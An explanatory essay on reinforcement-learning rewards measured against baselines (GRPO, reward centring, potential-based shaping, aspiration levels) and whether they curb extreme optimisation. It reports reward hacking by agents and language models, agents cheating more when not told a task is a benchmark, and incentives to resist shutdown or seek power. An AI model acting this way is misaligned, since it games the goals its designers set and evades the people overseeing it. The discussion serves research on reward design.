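# Do rewards measured against a baseline limit how hard an AI agent optimises?

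## What does it mean to reward an agent relative to a baseline?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score, the reward. It first became famous through game-playing programs, and more recently it has become a standard way to train language models to reason. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that rely on it. Training usually aims for as much reward as possible, with no amount that counts as enough.

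Several lines of research reward an agent for how an outcome compares with a baseline, rather than for the outcome's size alone. The baseline might be the agent's last result, a target, or the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. Many of these schemes, though not all, are partly intended to give the agent less to gain from extreme behaviour. Whether they do depends on details that look minor when written down.

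### The parts of the problem

An agent might, for example, run a widget factory. Each morning the factory is in some *state*, which includes how much steel it has, how many machines work and how many orders it has. The agent takes an *action*, such as buying steel or adding a night shift. The factory then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, such as one point per widget. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

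Training tries to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a point today, and a point the day after is worth 0.81. If each widget earns one point, a factory that makes 100 widgets a day forever has a return of 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000. The optimal policy is the one with the highest return, averaged over chance events in the environment.

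Discounting keeps the sum finite, but the return still rises with every extra widget, so there is no level at which the agent has enough. Making 110 widgets a day gives a return of 1,100, and making 1,000 a day gives 10,000.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they use a *proxy* reward, which is based on something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. According to Goodhart's law, such a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or programs aim at it. *Reward hacking* is the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the agent scores highly on the proxy in a way its designers did not want.

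The best-known case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, its score averaged 20% above that of human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the problem to the rewards for hitting targets. Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a goal easier to learn, and here those rewards changed which policy was best.

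Under the strict definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot is rewarded for the attic alone, cleaning only the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), but has lower true value. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among its eight possible choices of rooms, but this depends on the short list of choices. Once policies may act at random in any proportion, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two order all policies identically or one of them is constant.

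This result shows what could happen, but not that a training run will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for that movement in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by varying how hard the agent optimises. One of their methods adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. A large bonus keeps the policy close to random, and as the bonus shrinks, the policy commits to whatever scores best. They ran experiments in thousands of small artificial environments (grids, trees, random networks of states), with one reward function as the true reward and another as the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy got stronger. Because the rewards were drawn at random, this figure doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs with rewards that people write on purpose, but it does show that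 the effect doesn't require an unusual set-up.

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can eventually reduce the true reward. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Improving the proxy means moving through this solid in a certain direction. As long as that direction is less than a right angle away from the true reward's direction, both improve together. But when the path hits a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The further the proxy is optimised, the more likely such a turn becomes. Their remedy is to stop training at the last point where they can prove that no such turn has happened, given a bound on how wrong the proxy is, though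 this can sacrifice a lot of reward.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on a blog post summarising *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this picture misses the usual problem. If the proxy is never off by more than some small ε, the policy that looks best falls short of the true best by at most 2ε, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. So real disasters need a proxy that breaks down completely in some region. Wentworth's example is the Soviet nail factory that was rewarded by the number of nails and made masses of tiny useless ones. A co-author of the paper replied that many cases do involve rewards that agree only on the behaviour seen so far, and that such rewards would not count as close by the paper's measure. I think the two accounts are compatible, but Wentworth's is more useful for cases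 like the nail factory.

A widget count may be a good measure of the owner's interests between 90 and 110 but useless at 1,000, if the agent reached that number by making the widgets out of cardboard.

Reward hacking does not always require strong optimisation, though. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a small grid version of the boat race without telling them the objective. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, it scored badly even on points, averaging 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged 24.07. Weaker pressure to maximise the score would not have fixed this. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the reward, the gap between the visible score and the hidden measure of good behaviour widened because the models settled on the first behaviour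 that earned reward.

The problem persists. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Among models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Low rates on tests may understate how often agents cheat elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying it as a benchmark.

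### Why "more is always better" is a separate worry

A reward with an upper limit can still reward the wrong thing. If the factory agent gets one point when the counter reads 100 and nothing otherwise, it gains nothing by making a thousand widgets, but it can still get the point by tampering with the counter.

A reward can also be correct and still have no upper limit. Suppose the owner values every widget equally and nobody can fool the counter. After making 1,000 widgets, the agent still has as much to gain from the next one as it did after ten, so it still has reason to buy more steel and to prevent anyone from switching the factory off. Skalse and colleagues point to arguments that optimising a reward tends to lead to power-seeking, which is a worry with capable agents even when the reward contains no obvious mistake.

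If a thousand widgets would ruin the neighbourhood, then a point per widget was the wrong reward, so in principle there is only one worry here. But nobody can write the correct reward, because it would have to assign a value to every side effect of every way of making widgets. The owner usually knows only that about 100 widgets, made in the ordinary way, would be fine. Baseline schemes try to use that knowledge.

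### The general form

Most of the schemes fit one formula:

reward = f(outcome − baseline)

The outcome may be a widget count or the ordinary reward. The formula leaves three choices open, and those choices matter more than the formula.

One is what to use as the baseline. The main candidates are these:

- The agent's own past reward, so that it has to beat yesterday's result or a running average (the "hedonic treadmill" is the human counterpart).
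- The agent's expectation, so that only a better result than it predicted counts as good.
- A set point, such as 100 widgets in the warehouse, from which a deviation in either direction is bad.
- A target, or aspiration level, which the agent should reach and need not exceed.
- The default course of events, meaning the world as it would have gone without the agent's interference.
- A reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

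The last two fit the formula loosely, since designers normally keep the ordinary reward and subtract a penalty for distance from the baseline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version for language models, which is the score from a learned judge of answers minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β means a larger penalty for the same movement. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as β falls.

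The effect also depends on the shape of f. A straight-line f only subtracts the baseline, while one that bends also changes how much outcomes are worth relative to each other. A bent f can go flat above the baseline (a cap), fall on both sides of it (a two-sided penalty), or drop more steeply for losses than it rises for gains, as in prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks.

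Finally, baselines differ in whether the agent's actions can change them. A factory can't change a fixed baseline of 100 widgets, but if the baseline is the previous day's output, making fewer widgets on Monday makes the baseline easier to beat on Tuesday.

### The factory in numbers

This example compares four rules, using a baseline of 100 widgets a day. The cap in this example gives a score of zero for output of 100 or more and a negative score for anything less.

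| Widgets made | Plain reward | Plain subtraction | Cap at the baseline | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 110 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | −900 |

Subtracting the baseline lowers the reward but doesn't change the incentive, because going from 110 widgets to 1,000 still adds 890 points. Under the cap, the same increase adds nothing, but it doesn't reduce the reward either, so an agent that happens to make 1,000 widgets has no reason to cut back. Only the two-sided penalty gives a lower reward for 1,000 widgets than for 110.

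The difference also shows up in gambles. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 110 widgets and a reckless plan with even chances of 1,000 and none. Under plain reward it prefers the reckless plan, which averages 500 points against 110. It makes the same choice under subtraction, where the averages are 400 and 10. The cap reverses the choice, because the reckless plan then averages −50 against a certain 0. The two-sided penalty also reverses it, with −500 against −10. However, a bend in the reward function at the baseline is not enough by itself. If losses count double and gains count as they do under subtraction, the reckless plan still wins by 350 to 10, because nothing limits the reward for 1,000 widgets.

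## When does subtracting a baseline leave the agent's goal unchanged?

Most everyday baselines in reinforcement learning are used to make training faster or steadier, not to restrain the agent, and they don't change its goal. The goal stays the same whenever the total deduction is the same whatever the agent does, because every policy then loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

### Baselines in policy-gradient training

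A *policy-gradient* method learns by adjusting the policy's parameters, the numbers (together called θ) that determine how likely each action is. The agent tries an action, receives a reward, and changes θ to make that action more likely, by more if the reward was larger. With a baseline b, the change is proportional to

(r − b) ∇log π(a)

Here r is the reward, π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇log π(a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest.

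*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) gives a short proof that the baseline b has no effect on the average update. Its average effect is b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a), the probabilities cancel, leaving b × Σ ∇π(a), which is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

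The proof needs b to be the same for every action the agent might take in a given situation, though b can differ between situations. For language models, the derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets b depend on the question and on everything the model has written so far, but not on the next token (a word or piece of a word). A common choice for b is the expected return from the agent's current state. Subtracting this from the actual return gives an estimate of the action's *advantage*.

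Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual updates vary less, so the agent learns faster. Suppose the factory agent chooses each day between a day shift (100 widgets) and a night shift (110), with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the choice. The update multiplies the reward by +0.5 after a night shift and by −0.5 after a day shift. With no baseline, the parameter moves by +55 after a night shift and −50 after a day shift. The average is +2.5, in favour of the night shift, but the agent needs many days to detect such a small difference among such large swings. With a baseline of 105, the update is 5 × 0.5 after a night shift and −5 × −0.5 after a day shift, which is +2.5 both times.

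The average reward isn't always the best baseline. If the agent already picks the night shift 90% of the time, the average is 109, and the updates are 0.1 after a night shift and 8.1 after a day shift. A baseline of 101 makes both updates 0.9. This baseline comes from Peter Dayan's rule for two-action problems, which weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. Weaver and Tao recover this rule as a special case. For long-running tasks, they show that the constant baseline that gives the lowest variance approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best constant was about 60% of the average reward at γ = 0.4 and almost equal to it at γ = 0.99.

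Lower variance may not fully explain why baselines help. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the agent tries a rare action. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every action becomes more likely when the agent tries it, including bad ones. An unlucky run of bad actions can make them so likely that the agent never tries the best one. Subtracting the policy's expected reward makes below-average actions less likely when tried. With a suitable learning rate, the policy then converges on the best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so it can't explain the difference. The paper concludes that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

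Taking cautious steps during learning does not limit how strongly the resulting behaviour is optimised, because a cautious learner reaches the maximum more reliably.

### Subtracting the average reward

When a task has no natural end, researchers often judge an agent by its average reward per step. Learning methods for this setting add up r(s) − r̄, the reward in each state minus the average.

At first sight this is a treadmill on which the agent can't get ahead, since rewards minus their own average come to zero in the long run, however good the policy. But an agent that averages 100 widgets a day and tries a method that makes 110 sees a difference of +10, so it adopts the method. The average rises to 110, and now a method that makes 120 gives +10. Nothing in this process says when to stop. The differences tell the agent which actions to favour, while the ranking of whole policies still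 depends on r̄ itself, and higher is better. (An agent that can plan around a moving average raises other problems.)

*Reward centring* applies the same subtraction to ordinary discounted learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns from the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the small differences between these returns matter for choosing actions, but the learner also has to estimate the 100 they share, and errors in that estimate can hide the differences. After centring, the expected returns are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

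Naik and colleagues then trained agents to accept or reject jobs arriving at a set of servers, and added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward. In a task that never ends, this can't change which policy is best. But it substantially changed the behaviour of standard Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, while Q-learning with centring behaved much the same whatever the constant. Centring can also bring large gains in bigger problems, such as simulated robot control, where *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average improvements in reward rate of between 9% and 158%. So subtraction leaves the goal unchanged, but it may help a real learner get much closer to that goal.

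### Rewarding progress

Another common baseline is the agent's own previous position. In *potential-based shaping*, introduced by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the designer writes down a potential Φ(s), a rough score of how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

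The agent can move this baseline, since its actions determine which state it is in. Even so, the bonus never changes which policy is best. Over the first three steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent didn't choose that state.

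Suppose the factory's potential is the number of half-finished widgets, currently 50, and γ = 0.9. An agent looking for easy progress might scrap all 50 one day and rebuild them the next. Scrapping them gives a bonus of −50, and rebuilding them gives +45, or 40.5 after discounting, for a total of −9.5. If the agent instead leaves the stock alone for those two days, it gets −5 each day, and the second −5 is discounted to −4.5, so the total is also −9.5.

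Subtracting the previous potential leaves the agent's goal unchanged only if the bonus counts setbacks as well as progress. If it ignores setbacks, the agent loses nothing by undoing its progress and is rewarded for redoing it, so it can repeat the cycle for ever. In the classic case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for getting closer and learned to ride in circles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a one-sided bonus of this kind on small grid worlds in which an agent has to find the gap in a wall or in a line of lava. The agent did not learn the task in any of their 20 runs. They calculate that stepping back and forth between two squares could earn about 2 points in total, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

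Dropping the subtraction and rewarding the agent simply for being in promising states is also risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which the agent must pass through a state with reward −1 to reach one with a large reward M, and then spends a long time back at the start. If the proxy reward for the intermediate state is M/20 instead of −1, the agent does best on the proxy by staying in that state permanently. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible.

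Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why a potential-based bonus does. It shows that a Q-learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. The bonus therefore acts as a starting estimate, which the learner can correct with experience.

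The choice of potential still affects how quickly an agent learns. In the lava world, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest path to the goal than with no bonus. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear improvement.

### Comparing a language model's answers with each other

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each answer's reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and two out of eight are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so correct answers score 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Using the group average avoids training a second large model to predict the reward.

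Strictly, this baseline breaks the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the action, because the average includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the only effect is a slightly smaller learning step, because subtracting the average reward of all eight answers gives exactly 7/8 of the result of subtracting the average of the other seven.

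Nor does the comparison set a level that is good enough. As the model improves, the average rises, and an answer that used to beat it may start to fall short. Training does stop pushing when all eight answers are correct, but only because the reward can't go above 1. If the reward is an open-ended score from a learned judge, some answers will usually beat the average and training will keep favouring them. (GRPO also includes a separate penalty for moving away from a reference model, which some later versions leave out.)

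GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary, and this step does change the goal. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick set out the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, plain subtraction maximises the average of p, but adding the division, with large groups, maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. An improvement of one percentage point then counts about 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

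Both objectives are highest when the model answers everything correctly, so the division doesn't change the ideal result. It can matter if the model has to trade one question off against another. Suppose it could either get two questions right 60% of the time each, or get one right every time and the other 15% of the time. The first option has the higher average, 60% against 57.5%, but the second has the higher total under the arcsine objective, 3.94 against 3.54.

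How much this matters in practice depends on the problems. Using success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of training effort spent on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7% when groups are large. With groups of eight, a simulation gave a smaller change, from 14.3% to 17.0%. In the same simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulated model had a separate parameter for each problem, so learning about one problem could not help or hurt it on another. A real language model might behave differently.

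By Bay and Yearick's formula, an evenly split group still produces the largest update in GRPO, although dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. All else being equal, a group of eight split seven to one produces an update 66% as large, compared with 44% without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the bias when it describes GRPO as putting most of its emphasis on questions that are almost decided and very little on evenly split ones.

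A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update, so some versions of the method discard these groups and sample new ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the surviving groups give a biased baseline, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, groups of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer average about 15% right, so the baseline is three times too high. With plain subtraction, however, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so the average direction of training on that question is still correct. Replacing them gives the question more weight relative to others, much as dividing by the standard deviation does.

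None of this limits how hard the model optimises. If anything, the arcsine objective increases the pressure to raise the success rate from 95% to 100%. The division could also undo a reward designed to level off, since it magnifies small differences in reward within a group.

### When the agent decides how long the task lasts

Subtracting a baseline can change the agent's goal mainly when the agent can influence when the task ends. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until it decides to stop. Without a baseline, it never stops. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward doesn't change that, because the agent still gains 0.5 points per step. But if the designer subtracts 1.5, the agent loses 0.5 points per step, so it stops at once.

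After n steps, the total deduction is n times the baseline, so an agent that chooses n can change how much is deducted. In a task that never ends, the deduction would be the same for every policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, subtracting 1.5 per step would lower every policy's return by 15 points.

Reward centring can therefore remove the incentive to finish a task that has an end. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the fastest route earns the highest total reward. The average reward is −1, so after centring every reward is zero, and wandering for ever is as good as reaching the goal.

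Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem because they subtract the baseline from the whole remaining return once per decision, rather than from each reward. Suppose an agent can stop now for 0 points or continue for ten steps for 10 points. Subtracting a policy-gradient baseline of 5 changes these returns to −5 and +5, so continuing still scores higher. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward instead leaves stopping at 0 but lowers continuing to −5, so stopping scores higher.

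A per-step deduction could be useful as a limit, but only on how long the agent works. If a factory's output halves every day, from 100 widgets to 50 to 25, and the designer subtracts 30 a day, the agent gains 70 and then 20, and it stops before the third day, when it would lose 5. It still makes as many widgets as it can on each of the first two days. The deduction also gives the agent a reason to end the task by any available means, including breaking the factory. If the deduction is too small, the agent still has a reason to prevent anyone else from ending the task.

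Potential-based shaping needs a special rule for the same reason. The agent gets a bonus for entering a promising state and loses it on leaving, so if the task ends there, the agent keeps the bonus. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must therefore be zero in every state where the task can end.

This rule keeps the best policy unchanged, but it can mislead an agent early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potentials that ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the task, so its potential had to be 0 too. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal got an immediate bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and only 0.12 for the best step forward. The bonuses add up to the same total over the whole episode either way, so dying is never the best plan. But early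 in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often.

GRPO usually avoids the problem, because the model receives one reward for a complete answer and a longer answer doesn't incur more deductions. But the original method also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. They removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, but kept the group average as the baseline. In their tests, wrong answers became substantially shorter and accuracy didn't suffer.

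## What does an agent do when the baseline is its own past or expected reward?

A pay rise or a new car makes people happier for a while, and then they get used to it. Psychologists call this *habituation*, and call its long-run result the *hedonic treadmill*, because the person keeps moving without getting any happier. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) cite studies of lottery winners, accident victims and people who married or divorced. Most of these studies found that happiness eventually returned to its earlier level.

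People don't always adapt fully to gains, though. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the gap showed no sign of closing. The effect on their happiness was significantly smaller than the effect on their life satisfaction.

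Moods adapt much faster. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people choose 150 times between guaranteed sums and gambles, and rate their happiness every two or three rounds. They made money on average but ended no happier than they began. Their ratings depended on what they had recently expected and on *prediction errors*, the differences between what a gamble paid and its expected payout. A reward from five rounds earlier had about 8% of the effect of a new one. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones.

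In experiments, artificial agents with relative rewards have mostly collected more reward than ordinary agents, even though habituating in this way might seem to give an agent less reason to go to extremes, since no reward would stay attractive for long.

### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike define the "happiness" of a reinforcement-learning agent, leaving aside whether it feels anything, as its prediction error:

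happiness = r + γV̂(next) − V̂(now)

Here r is the reward and V̂ is the agent's estimate of its future return. Suppose the factory agent makes 100 widgets a day and knows it. With γ = 0.9, its estimate is 1,000, so its happiness on an ordinary day is 100 + 900 − 1,000 = 0. A new machine then raises output to 110 permanently, and the agent realises this at once. Its happiness that day is 110 + 990 − 1,000 = 100, with 10 from the day's extra widgets and 90 from the extra widgets it now expects. The next day, its happiness is 110 + 990 − 1,100 = 0. In general, an agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero, whatever its policy.

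The definition has only modest support as a model of people. When Daswani and Leike tested it on the phone data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model based on rewards alone. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in that game was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

Because this kind of happiness is only a measurement, the factory agent still maximises widgets, and would buy the machine even though its happiness will soon be back to zero. An agent that maximised happiness instead could do so by being pessimistic. If rewards are never negative and the agent fixes its estimate at −10 in every situation, its happiness is r − 9 + 10 = r + 1, which is always positive. But an estimate that never changes doesn't help the agent choose actions, so it wouldn't act sensibly. Daswani and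 Leike write that an agent trying to maximise its own happiness "is no longer a reinforcement learner".

### Learning from a relative reward

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained agents on a reward that does include expectations and comparisons. They wanted to know why people have these traits at all, given how much unhappiness they cause. Their reward is

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

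The first term is the ordinary reward. The second, called Expect, subtracts Q, the agent's current estimate of the return from the action it has just taken. The third, called Compare, subtracts an aspiration level ρ (rho), which the designer chooses. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1.

The agents learned from f by Q-learning, but Dubey and colleagues scored them on the total of r. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights and many aspiration levels, and reported the highest-scoring agent of each kind. They were therefore looking for the reward that makes an agent most successful, not for one that makes it moderate.

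Most of the experiments used a 7×7 grid with walls, where a square with food gives the agent 1 point for each step it spends there. Two poison squares give −1, two sinkholes are hard to leave, and everything else gives 0. In the simplest version, the agent can stay on the food after finding it. In another, reaching the food sends the agent to a random square, so it has to find its way back. In a third, the food moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps.

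| World | Steps | Plain reward | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent sent away from food | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

### Why high aspirations help an agent search

Dubey and colleagues explain the advantage of comparison with a corridor of four squares, where the agent starts at one end and the food is at the other. All its estimates start at 0. An agent with ρ = 0.95 gets −0.95 on the starting square, so its estimate for that square falls below 0 and it moves to the untried square next to it, whose estimate is still 0. This repeats until the agent reaches the food, where it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and stays. An agent on plain reward gets 0 on every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones and wanders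 until it finds the food by luck.

Since ρ is constant and the task never ends, Compare is the same subtraction as in the previous section. It can't change which policy is best, only how the agent searches. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.9 per step lowers every possible return by 0.9/0.01 = 90. An agent whose estimates start at 0 is therefore 90 points too optimistic about everything it hasn't tried.

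*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting a constant from every reward is equivalent to starting with higher estimates of future reward. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, this subtraction helped Q-learning more than a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares did.

For a Compare-only agent with a fixed ρ, comparison is exactly equivalent to optimistic starting estimates. A plain Q-learner that started with every estimate at ρ/(1 − γ) would have estimates exactly that much higher at every step, so it would rank the actions in the same order and make the same choices. Dubey and colleagues disagree, reporting that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, though that may be true of agents that also use Expect or whose aspiration level changes.

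A later experiment also suggests that a constant deduction is enough. *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) used similar grids without poison or sinkholes, and subtracted a "pain" signal based on the agent's belief that it was in pain. In the "chronic pain" version, the agent's observations carry no information about whether it is in pain, so the belief stays at about 0.78 and the penalty is constant. With moving food, subtracting this penalty from plain reward raised the best agent's score from 1,587 to 4,143, close to the 4,194 reached by an agent with Expect and Compare and no pain signal.

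### What expectations add

Expect does more than subtract a constant, because Q depends on what the agent has learned. When an agent stays on the food for ever, its estimate settles at the value where Q = f + γQ. With γ = 0.99, this gives three very different values for the same food:

- On plain reward, Q = 1 + 0.99Q, so Q = 100.
- With Compare alone and ρ = 0.95, Q = 0.05 + 0.99Q, so Q = 5.
- With Expect and Compare at full weight, Q = (1 − Q) + 0.05 + 0.99Q, so Q = 1.04.

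These values matter when the food moves. An agent trained on plain reward gets 0 on the old square, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate falls by 0.1% per step, so it would take about 690 steps to drop from 100 to 50. With Compare, the empty square gives a reward of −0.95, and the estimate falls from 5 to zero in about 51 steps. Adding Expect cuts this to about seven steps. In Dubey and colleagues' corridor, the plain agent still hadn't found the new food 50 steps after the move.

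Habituation through Expect makes an agent more impatient. Rearranging the terms in the learning rule shows that an agent with weight w₂ on Expect behaves exactly like an ordinary Q-learner with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂) and a learning rate 1 + w₂ times as high. The best agent in the world with moving food had w₂ = 0.1, which lowers its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. It therefore valued a reward ten steps away at about 35% of its full value, instead of 90%.

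Impatience can rule out some ambitious plans. Suppose the factory agent could close for a day, losing 100 widgets, to install a machine that makes 50 extra widgets every day from then on. With γ = 0.9, the extra widgets are worth 450, so a plain agent installs the machine. If the reward is r + (r − Q), the effective discount factor is 0.45 and the extra widgets are worth only about 41, so the agent doesn't install it.

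But impatience doesn't make the agent content with less reward. If it can make 1,000 cardboard widgets today instead of 100 proper ones, it still prefers the 1,000. A shorter horizon doesn't prevent this, because the reward is immediate.

A full prediction error would not have this effect. Dubey and colleagues' Expect term subtracts the estimate for the current action but doesn't add back the discounted estimate for the next state. If the bonus included both estimates and they were held fixed, it would be a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

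### Aspirations that are too high or too low

An aspiration level that is too high can make an agent avoid what it is looking for. Dubey and colleagues found this in a 13×13 world where reaching the food moves the agent to another location. The best Compare-only agent scored 103, while an agent that also used Expect scored 130.

To find out why, the researchers removed the poison and sinkholes and always sent the agent back to its starting square. Every visit to that square gave a small negative reward, so the agent's estimate of the square's value kept falling. Because eating led straight back there, the agent began to rate the food as bad too. In one run, it stayed near the food more often than it ate. From the square next to the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one.

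The same problem showed up in the corridor with ρ set to 0.6, three times the best level. The agent had learned the right route by step 20, but by step 60 it was moving away from the food on one square and standing still on another. By step 100 it had recovered. This makes sense if comparison affects only the search, with the best policy unchanged and the agent's estimates temporarily misleading.

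Expect prevents the aversion by limiting how far estimates can fall. With ρ = 0.6, an agent that never received a reward would end up with an estimate of −60 under Compare, but only about −0.59 under Expect at the same weight. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped, raising the average score in the simplified large world from 132 to 145.

An aspiration level that is too low causes the opposite problem. With ρ = −0.1, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for every empty square, so it keeps returning to squares it knows and will probably never find the food. It does stop striving, but only because it is satisfied without any food. Lowering ρ would not make an agent eat a moderate amount, since a fixed ρ doesn't change how much food is best.

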